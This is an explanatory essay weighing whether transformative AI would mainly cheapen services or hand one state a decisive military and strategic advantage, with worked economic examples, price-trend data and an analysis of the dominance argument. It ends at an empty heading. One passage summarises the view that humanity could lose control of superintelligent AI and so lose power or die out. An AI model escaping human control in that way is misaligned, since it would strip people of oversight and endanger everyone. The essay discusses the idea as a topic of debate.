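# Would transformative AI mainly make services cheaper, or give one state a decisive military and strategic advantage?

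## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about what it would mainly bring. Some picture firms selling software that drafts contracts, writes programs and interprets medical scans for a small part of what a professional charges, making services cheaper almost everywhere. Others picture a state keeping the technology to itself and using it to overpower its rivals. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a literature review for the research organisation RAND Europe, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) found both ideas in the research on AI and geopolitics. In that research, AI could change the balance of power through economic growth or through military capability.

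The same AI systems could make services cheaper or give one state a decisive military and strategic advantage, so the question is both technical and political. The technical part is what AI can do, how reliably and at what cost. The political part is whom the owners of AI allow to use it, and for what. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or help an intelligence service break in, depending on what its owners allow.

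The leading AI models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. They are weaker at open-ended work whose results are hard to check.

### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept underestimating how large a change that meant, so Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two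 world wars produced. The term "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a far smaller change.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports in a commentary on the paper. If the historical average were 2% a year, the threshold would be 6 to 10%, and output per worker would double in roughly 7 to 12 years instead of 35. This definition fits commercial effects better than military ones, because an AI that a government reserved for its armed forces might radically change world politics with little effect on measured productivity.

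*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a stricter test: machines must be able to perform every economically valuable task better than people, without help, and so automate all human labour "if implemented". The phrase "if implemented" means that AI could meet this test even if nobody used it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also defined by ability. Negele and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Other definitions differ mainly on whether they include physical work. OpenAI's definition covers "most economically valuable work", which arguably includes manual labour, while the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, describes AGI only in terms of cognitive tasks. An AI limited to cognitive work could make legal advice cheaper at once, but a state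 would still need factories and workers to turn the AI's designs into drones or missile interceptors.

The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. Negele and colleagues sketch a plausible sequence in which AI automates AI research first, then science more broadly, then most office work, and finally physical work. If that happened, a leading developer might have AI that was speeding up its own improvement some time before customers got cheaper services such as accountancy.

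### Decisive strategic advantage and diffusion

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Having the world's best army or largest economy is not enough to meet this standard. Whether a technology is enough also depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

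A state can hold such an advantage without using it. The United States may have done so in the first year of the atomic bomb, though readers disagreed about this in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. One suggested that the United States may have had a decisive advantage, which it did not try to use, because it could have struck Soviet cities and gone on building bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and an attack might only have provoked Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

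Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first have it to other firms, sectors and countries. It requires more than access, since a ministry may hold a licence for the best model but lack the staff or records to do anything useful with it. Analysts therefore speak of adoption capacity, meaning the money, skills and organisation a state needs to use a technology effectively. Services become cheap around the world only if AI spreads, whereas a leading state that wants a decisive advantage has to stop the spread or stay ahead of it. A third view is therefore that the outcome depends mostly on how well other states can adopt what the leader invents.

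### Absolute and relative gains

A trade economist will usually judge a bargain by absolute gains, or whether each party ends up better off. A government worried about its security may instead judge it by relative gains, or whether it gains more than the other side. The Open University's *Relative gains*, a teaching text on China and the United States, traces the concern with relative gains to realism, which holds that states must look after themselves because no world government protects them. The realist Kenneth Waltz argued that even large gains for both parties will not bring them to cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". Realists also worry about dependence, such as a country's reliance on imported oil. Negele and colleagues foresee similar dependence in a division into "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers decide who gets access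 and on what terms.

An example shows how far the two standards can diverge. State A produces 100 units a year and state B produces 80. Companies in A develop AI services that raise output by 20% in any country that uses them, and A's government can allow or forbid sales to B. If it forbids them, A loses export income and its output reaches only 115 units.

| Case | A's output | B's output | Ratio of A to B | Combined output |
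|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 180 |
| A sells to B | 120 | 96 | 1.25 | 216 |
| A withholds, B goes without | 115 | 80 | 1.44 | 195 |
| A withholds, B buys the same services elsewhere | 115 | 96 | 1.20 | 211 |

A should sell if it wants the largest absolute gain, since selling leaves it with 120 units rather than 115, and B gains as well. If A cares about relative gains, it should withhold, because it ends up with 5 fewer units than if it sold while B ends up with 16 fewer, and the ratio between them rises from 1.25 to 1.44. Even if withholding cut A's gain from 20 units to 1, A would still improve its relative position as long as B stayed at 80. Forethought makes the same point about the United States, where blocking foreign sales of AI would lower national output but raise the country's share of future world output.

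In the last row, the plan fails because a third state sells B what A refuses to sell. A ends up poorer than it would have been and weaker relative to B than when it started. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) makes a related formal argument that pursuing relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less so among several. Forethought raises a practical case, in which a ban on American sales hands the business to Chinese companies.

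States do not always care about relative gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that the concern comes from the constraints states face, rather than from differences in what they want, as earlier writers had thought. If so, A might sell to a neighbour that could never threaten it but refuse the same sale to a rival. Refusing has its own dangers. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth, and the shifts in power that follow, as a cause of war.

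A ratio of 1.44 would leave A far short of world domination. To get there by economic means, A would have to keep widening its lead. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

### Cheaper services and the general price level

Arguments about whether AI will "bring prices down" often confuse relative prices with the general price level. A relative price is the price of one thing measured against the price of others. The general price level is the average price of everything people buy. Deflation is a fall in that level, and disinflation is a slowing of its rise. Legal advice can become far cheaper relative to housing without any deflation.

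Suppose a household spends 100 a month, 20 of it on services that AI can perform and 80 on everything else, and AI halves the price of those services. If no other price changes, the same purchases now cost 90, which is deflation of 10%. But central banks generally aim for low, positive inflation. One that wanted the purchases to cost 102 could cut interest rates and let spending push other prices up until everything else cost 92, a rise of 15%. Measured inflation would then be 2%, even though the price of the AI services relative to everything else had fallen by more than half.

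Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, drew a similar distinction before a Senate committee in July 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Fed's Warsh says AI-driven price pressures may not prove inflationary* (2026), he expected the construction of AI infrastructure to raise measured prices over the following year, since computer chips were already more expensive. He did not consider a one-time change in prices necessarily inflationary, and said that whether it became so was "up to the Federal Reserve". He had earlier written in a newspaper column, quoted in Mint's *Will Fed chair Kevin Warsh's AI optimism put him in a corner* (2026), that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force".

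Both of his statements can be true, because the spending on data centres comes before most of the productivity gains. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects more inflation in the near term and modest disinflation within a few years, as Irwin (2026) reports in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*. Alberto Musalem, in the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* (2026), called the extra demand real and the evidence for a lasting rise in productivity inconclusive. By November US inflation was accelerating, and many of Warsh's colleagues blamed data centres, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. This is a problem for anyone who promised quick disinflation, but it is not evidence against legal or medical services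 becoming cheaper relative to other things.

Even if AI makes a service cheaper to produce, buyers may not pay less for it, because the price depends partly on what the owners of AI decide to charge. In an August 2026 speech on the Federal Reserve's website, Warsh asked how much of the surplus from AI would go to the owners of scarce assets, such as AI laboratories, chipmakers and energy producers, and how much would eventually reach businesses and consumers. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (2025), by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a bad case modelled by the economists Athey and Morton, in which workers in countries that import AI lose both their jobs and some of their purchasing power because monopolistic providers keep the gains.

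### Dominance, replacement and extinction

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three groups. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to become so superior that it could neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work people now do and to do it faster and at lower cost. They also expect separate states to survive, the economy to keep its basic structure, and no military technology to let one actor prevail over all the others. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and think humanity will probably die out or lose its power for good.

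The question sets the replacement doctrine, which expects transformative AI mainly to make services cheaper, against the dominance doctrine, which expects it to give one state a decisive military and strategic advantage. People who expect AI to cause human extinction largely share the dominance doctrine's forecast of fast progress, but they doubt that any state would still control the AI that was supposed to give it the advantage.

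Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that individual experts do not always stay within these groups. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both expect dramatic progress within a few years, as the dominance camp typically does, yet both have written essays about a future of automated work and faster science in which the political order more or less survives. Amodei has also written that a temporary lead in AI might become durable. Amadori and colleagues also take a position themselves. The four work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, and they end by urging governments to coordinate.

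A larger problem is that the replacement doctrine rules out a decisive advantage by definition, although in practice one state could gain such an advantage while services also become cheaper. A government could let its companies sell AI services at home and to allies while denying them to a rival. Forethought considers something close to this the most likely way for one bloc to outgrow the rest of the world, with the United States and its allies extending their current export controls on AI chips. Commercial success can also add to military strength, since, as Negele and colleagues observe, AI that improves planning, logistics and production would let a state field more and better-equipped forces with the same resources. In the two-state example, the 115 units that A produces after it cuts off B include any gains from AI making services cheaper for A's own citizens.

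## The case that AI would mainly make services cheaper

Most of the price of a service pays for somebody's time. A law firm or a clinic also pays for premises, equipment and insurance, but wages are usually its largest cost. People who expect AI mainly to make services cheaper argue that it could do part of this work for much less than a person charges. If competition then forces developers to sell AI for little more than it costs to run, most of the saving should reach the people who buy services, including those in states that are rivals of the developer's own.

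### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why services kept getting more expensive relative to goods, an effect now known as Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a factory worker and a music teacher both earn 20 an hour. The factory worker makes ten toys an hour, so the labour in each toy costs 2, and the labour in an hour's lesson costs 20. Better machines then let the factory worker make twenty toys an hour, and the wage doubles to 40. The labour in a toy still costs 2. But a lesson still takes an hour, and the music school must now pay its teachers 40 or they will leave for the factory. A lesson that used to cost as much as ten toys now costs as much as twenty.

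Nobody in this example is poorer, since an hour's wage buys as many lessons as before and twice as many toys. The cost disease is also only one reason services are expensive. Rules about who may practise law or medicine push prices up too. But the cost disease does suggest that prices would fall if a technology made service work more productive, as machines did for factory work.

### A worked example

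Suppose a service costs 100 to provide, of which 70 is wages, and AI takes over half the labour at a tenth of the price. The wage bill falls to 35, the AI costs 3.5, and other costs stay at 30, so the total falls by 31.5% to 68.5. If such services make up 20% of household spending and providers pass on the whole saving, the household's usual purchases cost about 6.3% less. Spread over ten years, that is a fall of about 0.65% a year.

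Some of these assumptions matter much more than others:

| Case | Cost of the service (before: 100) | Fall in household costs | Fall per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half the labour at a tenth of the price | 68.5 | 6.3% | 0.65% |
| The same, but AI is free | 65 | 7.0% | 0.72% |
| The same as the first case, but people spend a fifth of the saved hours checking the AI's work | 75.5 | 4.9% | 0.50% |
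| AI does half the labour at half the price | 82.5 | 3.5% | 0.36% |
| AI does 90% of the labour at a tenth of the price | 43.3 | 11.3% | 1.20% |

AI that costs a tenth as much as human labour would save almost as much money as free AI, because nearly all the remaining cost would be human work, rent and equipment. Once AI is that cheap, the saving depends mostly on how much of the work it can do.

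The cost disease would also still affect the half that people still do. If productivity gains elsewhere raised wages by 10%, the remaining labour would cost 38.5 instead of 35, and the service in the first case would cost 72. This effect would matter less as AI took over more of a service.

### The falling price of AI

Training a leading model is very expensive, but each use after that costs only computing time and electricity. If two developers have models of similar quality, either can win customers by cutting its price, and doing so is profitable as long as the price stays above the cost of running the model.

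Prices have fallen as this argument predicts. The research group Epoch AI found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to a summary in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, an AI that costs as much as a person for some task today would cost less than a tenth as much a year from now.

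The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology remove that premium.

Other estimates vary widely. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), earlier research put the yearly fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. Another study found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only about 3-fold on a harder one. The Spanish technology site Xataka notes in *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* that Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests without improving them as much at real work.

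A more serious problem is that clients pay for finished work rather than test answers. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the cost of finishing open-ended work includes failed attempts, checking, and the person who approves the result, and expected this cost to fall much more slowly. There is some evidence for this. Epoch AI (2026) reported in November, in *Our latest work*, that it had tried six models, including the strongest available, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. If people have to check what AI produces, the saving in the example shrinks from 31.5 to 24.5, even when the AI costs almost nothing.

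### Who keeps the gains

Cheap AI would not help consumers much if innovators normally kept most of the value of their inventions. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much they keep by comparing profit margins with productivity growth in American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept much of the gain, margins should have been clearly higher when productivity was growing fast. They were only slightly higher, which implied that innovators kept about 7% of the saving from a new technology in its first year. Nordhaus assumed that this share then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors copied or overtook the technology, a rate consistent with data on how long firms renew their patents.

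On these figures, an invention that cut the cost of a product from 100 to 90 would sell for 90.70 in its first year and about 90.10 ten years later. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of an innovation's value to society over its whole life, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3%, and that most of the rest goes to consumers. A blogger at Econlib (2004) doubted that the 2.2% should be treated as settled, but was not surprised that it was so low, since all corporate profits together are only 10 or 15% of GDP.

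The average also hides large differences between industries. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains that drug companies, which have strong patents, may keep much of the value of a new medicine. Better weather forecasts, by contrast, benefit almost everyone except the forecaster. Nordhaus expected innovators in computing and the internet to keep especially little because new firms could enter easily and because information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Only the second reason clearly applies to AI. Competitors can cheaply imitate a model by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs, but very few companies can afford to build a leading model from scratch.

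The accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allow a rough test. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion the quarter before, but an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some expenses, fell from about 19% to about 15%. Nordhaus's 2.2% counts only profit above a normal return on investment, so it can't be compared with revenue, and by his measure a company with an operating loss is so far keeping none of the value it creates.

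That fits the argument for cheaper services, but it does not show that users get all the benefit. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, almost 60% of its revenue. Some of that money becomes profit for chipmakers and cloud companies, and no accounts show how much value Anthropic's customers got for what they paid.

Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that prices may be low because investors are covering part of the cost. This explains very little of Anthropic's pricing, since a price rise of about 3% would have covered its operating loss if customers had bought as much as before. OpenAI's losses were far larger, at $1.22 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Is AI governance even the right conversation?*, a blog post by the consultancy Thoughtworks. OpenAI would have had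 to more than double its prices to break even on the same sales. But prices are falling 13-fold a year, so that increase would undo less than four months of the decline.

Investors hope that developers will keep more of the value they create in future. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. But investors have overestimated the share companies can keep before. Internet and computing companies gained nearly $6 trillion in market value in the late 1990s, which would have made sense if they could keep about 90% of the value they created. At the share Nordhaus estimated for American business as a whole, the gain should have been about $400 billion.

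### Whether a few developers could keep prices high

One objection is that only a few companies can build the best models, and they might avoid undercutting one another. A developer with no competitors could charge almost as much as the labour its AI replaces, in which case services would hardly get cheaper.

With less extreme market power, developers might charge half the human price instead of the tenth assumed in the main example. The cost of the service would still fall by 17.5%, more than half the original saving. Developers would also struggle to hold that price for long, because open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, soon offer similar abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. In *The Price of Intelligence is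 Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok says he thinks this competition threatens the leading developers less than it seems to, because their own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. But if those developers keep their customers by cutting prices, the customers still gain.

The protection is weaker for a service that needs the newest model, because the 13-fold fall applies to abilities that some model already has. The protection would disappear if one developer's lead began to grow. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, might cause this, and people who expect one state to gain a decisive advantage often rely on it in their arguments.

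Service providers may be a bigger obstacle to lower prices than AI developers. A law firm that does the work for 68.5 and faces little competition can go on charging 100. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) identifies three bottlenecks that could stop cheap AI from making legal help cheaper. Rules against practising law without a licence may keep consumers from using AI for legal advice, and people still have to supervise what it produces. The third bottleneck is that lawyers work against each other. If AI lets both sides in a dispute write twice as many filings for the same money, each filing costs half as much but winning the case costs as much as before.

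### How fast organisations can change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the three who wrote about legal services, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Sudden progress in methods does not remove the delays in the later stages.

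Electricity is the main historical example for this view. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

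AI is adopted even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and regulators to remain cautious with such tools and think society should regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear.

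They also warn against treating test results as a measure of useful work. Passing the bar exam shows that an AI can recall and apply legal knowledge, which is only part of what lawyers do. The tasks whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing legal filings, have no single correct answer against which to score a model.

Some of the evidence is now old. The essay cites an estimate that generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of American working hours in August 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. But a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025 found that only 7% used AI significantly and 27% did not use it at all, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners* (2026). The firms most often blamed a lack of AI skills.

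Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated their position, with Rishi Bommasani, in a way that allows for faster technical progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. They reject the belief that superintelligence would remove all obstacles, and they are equally critical of people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they would like researchers to ask how testing could become faster instead of only observing that it is slow.

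The three see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. If that gap lasts, AI will take over some parts of a service long before others.

Slow adoption affects prices mainly by spreading the same saving over more years. If households took 30 years to get the 6.3% saving in the example, their costs would fall by only about 0.2% a year. Adoption might also raise costs at first, while firms pay for training and new systems on top of their existing staff.

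The economist Tom Cunningham doubts that slow adoption could hold back a sufficiently capable AI. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham imagines AI that can do every task a person can, including physical work through robots, and supposes that the economy's potential output doubles every year. Even if adoption were so slow that actual output closed only 3.5% of the gap with potential output each year, it would be well over twice its starting level after five years, because the gap would be so large. Cunningham accepts that this conclusion depends on AI being able to do everything, and says that an economy with bottlenecks would not yet have AGI in this sense. The disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is therefore partly about whether such AI is coming soon, and only partly about how fast organisations adapt.

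### What cheaper services would mean for states

If developers sell to anyone who pays, the country that invents an AI gets only a small part of the benefit. In the example, AI replaces labour worth 35, and its developer receives 3.5. The other 31.5 goes to the buyer, who may live anywhere. The developer may also have to spend most of its 3.5 on computing.

A state's economic rank would then depend more on how well it uses AI than on whether it invented the technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has developed this idea into a theory of how great powers rise. In the earlier two-state example, A produced 100 and B 80, and AI raised output by 20% in both. If B instead gained 30% because it reorganised its firms and offices better, it would produce 104 against A's 120, and A's lead would shrink from 25% to about 15% even though A invented the technology.

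A country can adopt AI widely without leading in its development. CFR cites a Microsoft report that ranks countries by the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which had invested heavily in fast internet and in teaching digital skills, ranked near the top, while the United States ranked 24th. The ranking does not measure how much users gain, so it cannot show whose economy benefits most.

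Countries that depend on exporting routine services could lose out. The Mint opinion article *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good* describes how India spent three decades building an export industry in software development, customer support, legal work and back-office tasks. It warns that a job that used to take ten people may soon need six.

In the worked example, an Indian firm that used to bill a foreign client 100 would now bill 68.5 and pay 3.5 of that to an AI developer abroad. India would keep 65 of every 100 it used to earn, and the firm's workers would get 35 instead of 70. Lower prices might bring in more orders, but the firm would need about 54% more work for India to earn as much as before, and twice as much work to pay the same total wages. Workers who found equally good jobs elsewhere would reduce the loss, and Indian households and firms would also pay less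 for the services they buy at home. Whether India gained overall would depend on how these gains compared with the lost export income, and on how quickly its workers could move into other jobs.

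## The case that AI would give one state a decisive advantage

The forecast that AI will mainly make services cheaper assumes that developers will sell it to anyone who pays, including customers in rival states. People who expect AI to give one state a decisive advantage doubt that a government would allow such sales once it understood what the technology could do. Some officials already describe AI as decisive. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

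The argument is a chain of four claims, each of which relies on the ones before it:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research, and so improves much faster.
2. A developer that is a few months ahead when this happens soon has far more capable AI than anyone else.
3. The developer's home state uses this AI to invent new weapons and cyber tools and to manufacture weapons in huge numbers.
4. The state can then disarm its rivals before they respond.

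Nick Bostrom made an early version of this case in *Superintelligence*. He argued that much depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition took days or weeks, competing projects would probably not go through it at the same time, and the first could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it took many years, several projects would probably stay close together. The winner might create what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues).

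Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended all four claims in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned that a state might use AI to gain a "strategic monopoly" and reshape world affairs on its own terms. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used parts of the same argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

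### From a lead of months to a gap of years

The supply of good researchers limits how fast AI improves today. If AI could do their work, a developer could run as many copies as its chips allowed, and the copies might also help design better chips. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, read the letter as implying that full automation is close. Full automation has not happened yet. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in a second essay in November that current AI could not build its own successor without people.

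Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, and the leader's AI starts making research ten times as fast. In the six months before the follower reaches the same point, the leader makes five years' worth of progress at the old speed. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be by then under other assumptions, measured in the same way.

| Leader's head start | Research twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Thirty times as fast |
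|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 20 months | 5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
| 12 months | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |

The leader does not need a sharp threshold, because a gradual acceleration in research would also widen the gap, as long as research became much faster before the follower caught up. This answers an objection in *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in the security publication The Cipher Brief, that AI improves continuously and has no single threshold that gives anyone a decisive advantage.

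A more serious difficulty is that the follower might go through the same acceleration six months later. The leader's AI could be vastly better at any given moment, but the leader would have only six months to use each new ability before its rival had it too. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to stop the follower within that time. Amadori and colleagues describe this as part of the dominance doctrine, in which the winner shuts down all other AI programmes by threat or force.

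### From better AI to military superiority

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in troops, tanks or artillery. The Iraqis had time to dig in, and attacking dug-in troops normally takes three to five times as many soldiers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much.

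His own figures support only part of that range. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a little over ten times the normal speed. At ten times the speed, a lead of two or three years would produce a gap of 20 to 30 years, as in the Gulf War, but a one-year lead would produce a gap of only ten. Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. At the same speed, that lead would give the United States a military advantage of five to ten years. A six-month lead would produce a gap of the Gulf War's size only if military technology advanced 40 to 60 times as fast as usual.

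The coalition had also spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be decisive even against a nuclear-armed state.

He gives two reasons why a shorter gap might be enough. If AI went from human-level to far beyond it within months, the first state to have it might shut down enemy forces by hacking alone. Over a longer period, robots could build factories that build more robots, until the leading state had millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks that state's economy could then grow by tens of percent a year.

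Amodei described a less dramatic route to power in the ChinaTalk interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He compared very powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in every field. A state with such help would have faster scientific progress and economic growth, and be better at analysing intelligence and controlling drone swarms.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The conquest shows how badly a weaker side can misjudge a stranger's abilities, but it is poor evidence that technology alone is enough to win. Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war.

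### How the four claims combine

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each is 70% likely when all the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. Someone could therefore find every claim plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. The 70% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these probabilities.

The result is sensitive to the probability assigned to each claim. At 90% for each, the whole chain would be about 66% likely, and at 50% it would be about 6% likely. Even if only one claim were weaker, with three at 70% and the fourth at 30%, the total would drop to about 10%.

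This way of calculating can make an argument look weaker than it is, since almost anything looks improbable once it is split into enough steps. A state might also gain a decisive advantage in other ways, such as outgrowing its rivals over several decades without attacking them, so the total chance of a decisive advantage could be higher than the chance of this particular chain.

A government might also act on a chance of 24%, or even 6%, if the alternative were submission to a rival. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who want a coalition of democracies to win the race say it must try to stay ahead, but do not usually predict with confidence that it will win.

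### Forecasts that have come due

In a 2023 pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. At the end of 2026, no company has such a lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google has released four new models since mid-October and says the latest ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. The prediction was about later generations of models, so it could still come true in 2027, but the leaders would have to start pulling away soon.

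Aschenbrenner was right in 2024 that China could compete in AI, but the large Western lead he expected by default has not appeared. He thought Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies. He expected better algorithms to give Western developers an advantage equivalent to as much as ten or even 100 times more computing power, unless China stole the algorithms. He also warned that China could catch up through theft and by building power stations and data centres quickly. China has since narrowed the gap, though it remains behind in chip production, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. American security agencies say that Chinese companies narrowed it partly by distilling American models. China's Commerce Ministry calls the accusation groundless and says that many AI companies use distillation, according to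 KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

The forecasts about AI itself are harder to judge, because most of them gave only an earliest date. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and Amodei said his country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. AI's mathematical proofs since then support both forecasts, but its poor results in Epoch AI's trial on real work count against them. Many forecasters have recently moved to earlier dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives AI a somewhat less than even chance of being able to fully automate AI research in 2027.

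So far, predictions of fast technical progress have been more accurate than predictions that the leader would pull away. This record supports the claim that AI will automate its own development, but counts against the claim that a small lead will become a large one. However, the second claim is about what happens after research speeds up, and the acceleration Amodei describes is only a few months old.

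### Amodei's essay and its critics

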